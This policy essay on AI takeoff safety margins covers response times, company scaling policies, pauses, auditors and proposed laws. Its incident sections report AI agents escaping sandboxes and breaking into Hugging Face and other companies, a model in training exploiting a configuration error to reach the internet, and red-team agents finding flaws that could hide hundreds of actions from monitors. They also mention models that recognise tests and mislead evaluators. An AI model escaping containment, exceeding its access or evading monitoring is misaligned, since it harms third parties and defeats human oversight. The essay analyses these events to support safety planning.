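|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The required margin depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time, so halving the first reduces the margin as much as doubling the second. When capability doubles every month, a company that cuts its response from eight months to two needs a margin of 4 instead of 256. It would need the same margin if it kept the eight-month response and progress slowed to a doubling every four months. Shortening the response may be easier, because a company controls its own procedures but has little influence over its rivals.

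The formula assumes a steady pace, but in a takeoff the pace could change during the response. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, the margin for an eight-month response rises from 4 to a little over 5. If each later one takes half as long instead, infinitely many doublings fit into the eight months and no margin is large enough. Planners should therefore use the pace they expect by the end of the response. If being underprepared is the worse error, they should also assume a faster pace than their best guess.

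A company that stops development at the first sign of danger needs a much smaller margin, because its systems don't improve while it builds the safeguard. In Gan's scenario, the necessary safety research takes at least 17 months. If capability doubled every month and the company kept developing throughout, it would need a margin of a factor of about 130,000. If it stopped within two weeks, it would need a factor of 1.4. But competitors might not stop, and the company would still have the dangerous model on its computers.

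### Margins in developers' policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the point where its tests gave a warning and the point where a model became dangerous. The company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from later training and better tools. If a model triggered the warning before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

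Anthropic's buffer was larger than its testing interval because a model could narrowly miss the warning level in one test, and its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next. That would leave Anthropic only a further 1.5-fold growth in which to run the tests and stop. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 1.5-fold in just under two months. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thought possible, this would take about one month. That is long enough to stop a training run but probably too short to develop a new safeguard, so the buffer depended on the promise to pause.

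A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six, because Anthropic wanted to avoid rushed, low-quality tests. Better tests are worth having, but a longer interval can also lengthen the response time, since a danger that appears just after one test may go unnoticed until the next.

Under Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. It relies more on published risk reports and roadmaps for planned safeguards. The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the promise just as its models were becoming capable enough for it to matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written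 that leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If he is right, the exception for lacking a significant lead could apply most of the time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels of dangerous capability instead of a numerical buffer. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

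OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, six or seven months after the release of the first High model, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

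OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release only 25 days after its first announcement. This was possible partly because it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model. The six-month gap was useful because the company did some of the work during it, but the framework doesn't guarantee a gap of any particular length. At four times the pace, the gap would have been about six weeks.

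### The July attack on Hugging Face

Events in 2026 provide some real response times. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

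| Date | Event | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent gains forbidden internet access, and a team at OpenAI notices activity of this kind in late May | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal service | 40 |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain internet access the same day | 43 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 46 |
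| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 51 |
| 19 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to begin stopping the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 55 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run of this kind | 94 |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sign and a stop. In that time, capability would grow about 1.4-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 3.4-fold if it doubled every month. The repairs took another forty days, during which OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest run for longer.

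Most of the delay before the stop came from people not recognising what they had seen. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although another team had noticed some of it in May. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

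OpenAI then set itself time limits, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Uncertainty, a common cause of delay, now leads to a pause instead. The monitoring, which is part of the safety margin, uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

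### The September pause and what followed

The new arrangements faced a real test on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. A monitor caught it, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The time between the first sign of trouble and the stop had fallen from nearly eight weeks to less than a day.

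TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) said in its headline that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to do so. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks the models until someone repairs it. OpenAI was already using this for its most advanced research and planned to extend it to the rest.

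During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, though OpenAI found no easy way for them to do so without its monitors noticing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported more weaknesses on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that one of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A 35-second stop does not help against actions the monitors miss. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

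These response times are also for one of the easier kinds of problem. Engineers can close a route to the internet in days or weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to correct a model that had learned to hide its goals. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame about interviews by Axios, reports that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are more capable than any public system in mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control. Staff discussed keeping some of them inside the companies or halting the training of even more advanced ones. Keeping a model private prevents the public from misusing it, but doesn't stop it from escaping or speeding up AI research. On 22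 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

On 30 November, Anthropic said it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, so unlike OpenAI's pauses, it added time before anything had gone wrong. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than a hundred other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

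### How long laws take

If AI sped up every part of a response as much as it sped up AI research, the ratio of response time to doubling time would stay the same, and so would the margin needed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that capabilities could instead speed up more than safety research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's ability to react. Lawmaking is an obvious example of a response that could lag. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

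New York's governor signed the state's law on advanced AI in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If capability doubles every four months, it grows more than eightfold in between. Illinois will require outside audits of AI developers from 2028. A six-month takeoff that began in January 2027 would end about half a year before the first of these audits was due.

The delay matters most for laws not yet passed. Once a law is in force, an agency may be able to act under it within days, which is another reason to pass emergency powers in advance. But existing laws may not apply to the most important activity. Chan and colleagues found that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

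### Reports and embedded auditors

Outsiders often learn of a problem long after it happens. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic found three similar cases by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. A government that depends on such disclosures can't respond until a company has noticed the problem and decided to publish it.

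Chan and colleagues propose two ways to shorten this part of the response. Companies would give governments and outside auditors standard indicators, including how much of their AI research is automated, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Governments could also place auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

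Regular reports would mainly help people notice that research was speeding up. If companies reported every three months and capability was doubling every month, the figures could be three doublings out of date before the next report. An embedded auditor might notice a change the same day. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor who heard about the agents' activity in late May could have saved up to eight weeks, but only by recognizing its importance when OpenAI's leaders did not.

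Auditors are also less useful if the company chooses what they see, or if they can only write a report. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Amodei's proposal would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and separately let the government block a model that failed its safety tests. Together, these measures would help more than access alone, although models that recognise tests could still mislead the evaluators.

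The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help company directors more quickly notice a danger and decide what to do. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that thought it was falling behind could ignore an auditor's warning or leave the accord.

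### The option to shut experiments down

Noticing a danger helps little if nobody can act on it quickly. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause particular research tasks, which would shorten the time between a decision and a stop. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a company can make this delay very short in its own systems. A government would need a similar arrangement with every major developer, and would need to practise using it.

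The decision would probably take much longer than 35 seconds. Officials might disagree about the evidence, or fear stopping a valuable project because of a false alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suggests one way to deal with this, which is to make a temporary pause the default and let work restart once someone has shown that it is safe. A stop would also fail if a model had already copied itself elsewhere, or if the company were running research on computers the government didn't know about. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest running some automated research on isolated networks.

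They warn that if the system were badly designed, a government could use this power to slow down every company except one it favoured. Freedom Bunker quotes a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says Amodei has not explained how to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. Courts could review each use of the power, but they might have to do so afterwards so that the stop happens quickly enough.

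### Speed limits and waiting periods

A speed limit slows the growth that the margin has to cover, without changing the response time. Chan and colleagues suggest capping how much capabilities may increase in a given period. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing improvements in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a US law.

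One proposed safety margin is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a powerful new model to help build more advanced ones. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted a shorter, 14-day wait, and Freedom Bunker adds that safety work is exempt.

A waiting period sets a minimum time between model generations. Suppose AI could complete a round of improvement every week, and each round made it 20% more capable. The middle column of the table shows the growth over a year if each round still added 20%, however long it took. The last column shows the growth if the older model kept finding improvements at its usual weekly rate during the wait, and all of them went into the next model.

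| Waiting period | Growth in a year if each round adds 20% | Growth if the older model keeps finding improvements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,000-fold | 13,000-fold |
| 14 days | 24-fold | 3,500-fold |
| 60 days | 2.7-fold | 340-fold |
| 90 days | 2-fold | 150-fold |

The last column is probably more realistic, since the rule applies only to new models and a company would have every reason to keep using the old one. In that case, a 60-day wait still cuts the year's growth by a factor of about 40, but capability doubles roughly every six weeks, so an eight-month response would need a margin of about 50. A company might also make a series of changes, each too small to count as a new model, or describe research that improves capabilities as safety work.

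A direct cap on capability would deal with some of these problems, because it would apply however a company achieved its gains. But regulators would need a measure of capability that is hard to manipulate. If the cap depended on a set of benchmarks, companies could hold back performance on those tests while improving in other ways. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed a flexible limit on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, which would be even harder to measure.

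### Competition between developers

A company that voluntarily slows down alone falls further behind when progress is faster, which is also when slowing down is more necessary. If capability doubles every four months, a company that delays for six weeks would have been about 1.3 times as capable without the delay. If capability doubles every month, it would have been about 2.6 times as capable.

Companies have paused in 2026. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping work on any system it can't adequately safeguard, and it has delayed training and releases. But the pauses were fairly short, and not all rivals joined in. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. A company might accept a two-week delay for safety but not a six-month one, especially if investors expected it to stay ahead.

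Critics disagree about whether the companies should have this choice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and observes that Amodei called for a slower race while his own company was winning it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, and considers even its best safety practices badly inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

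A US law would reduce the pressure by applying the same delay to every American company, but it would not bind developers elsewhere. Amodei estimates that US laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers had no waiting period, a 90-day wait could use up that lead after two to four generations of models. Each country would need evidence that the other was also slowing down. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to check this before a takeoff begins, because they would have little time to develop them afterwards.
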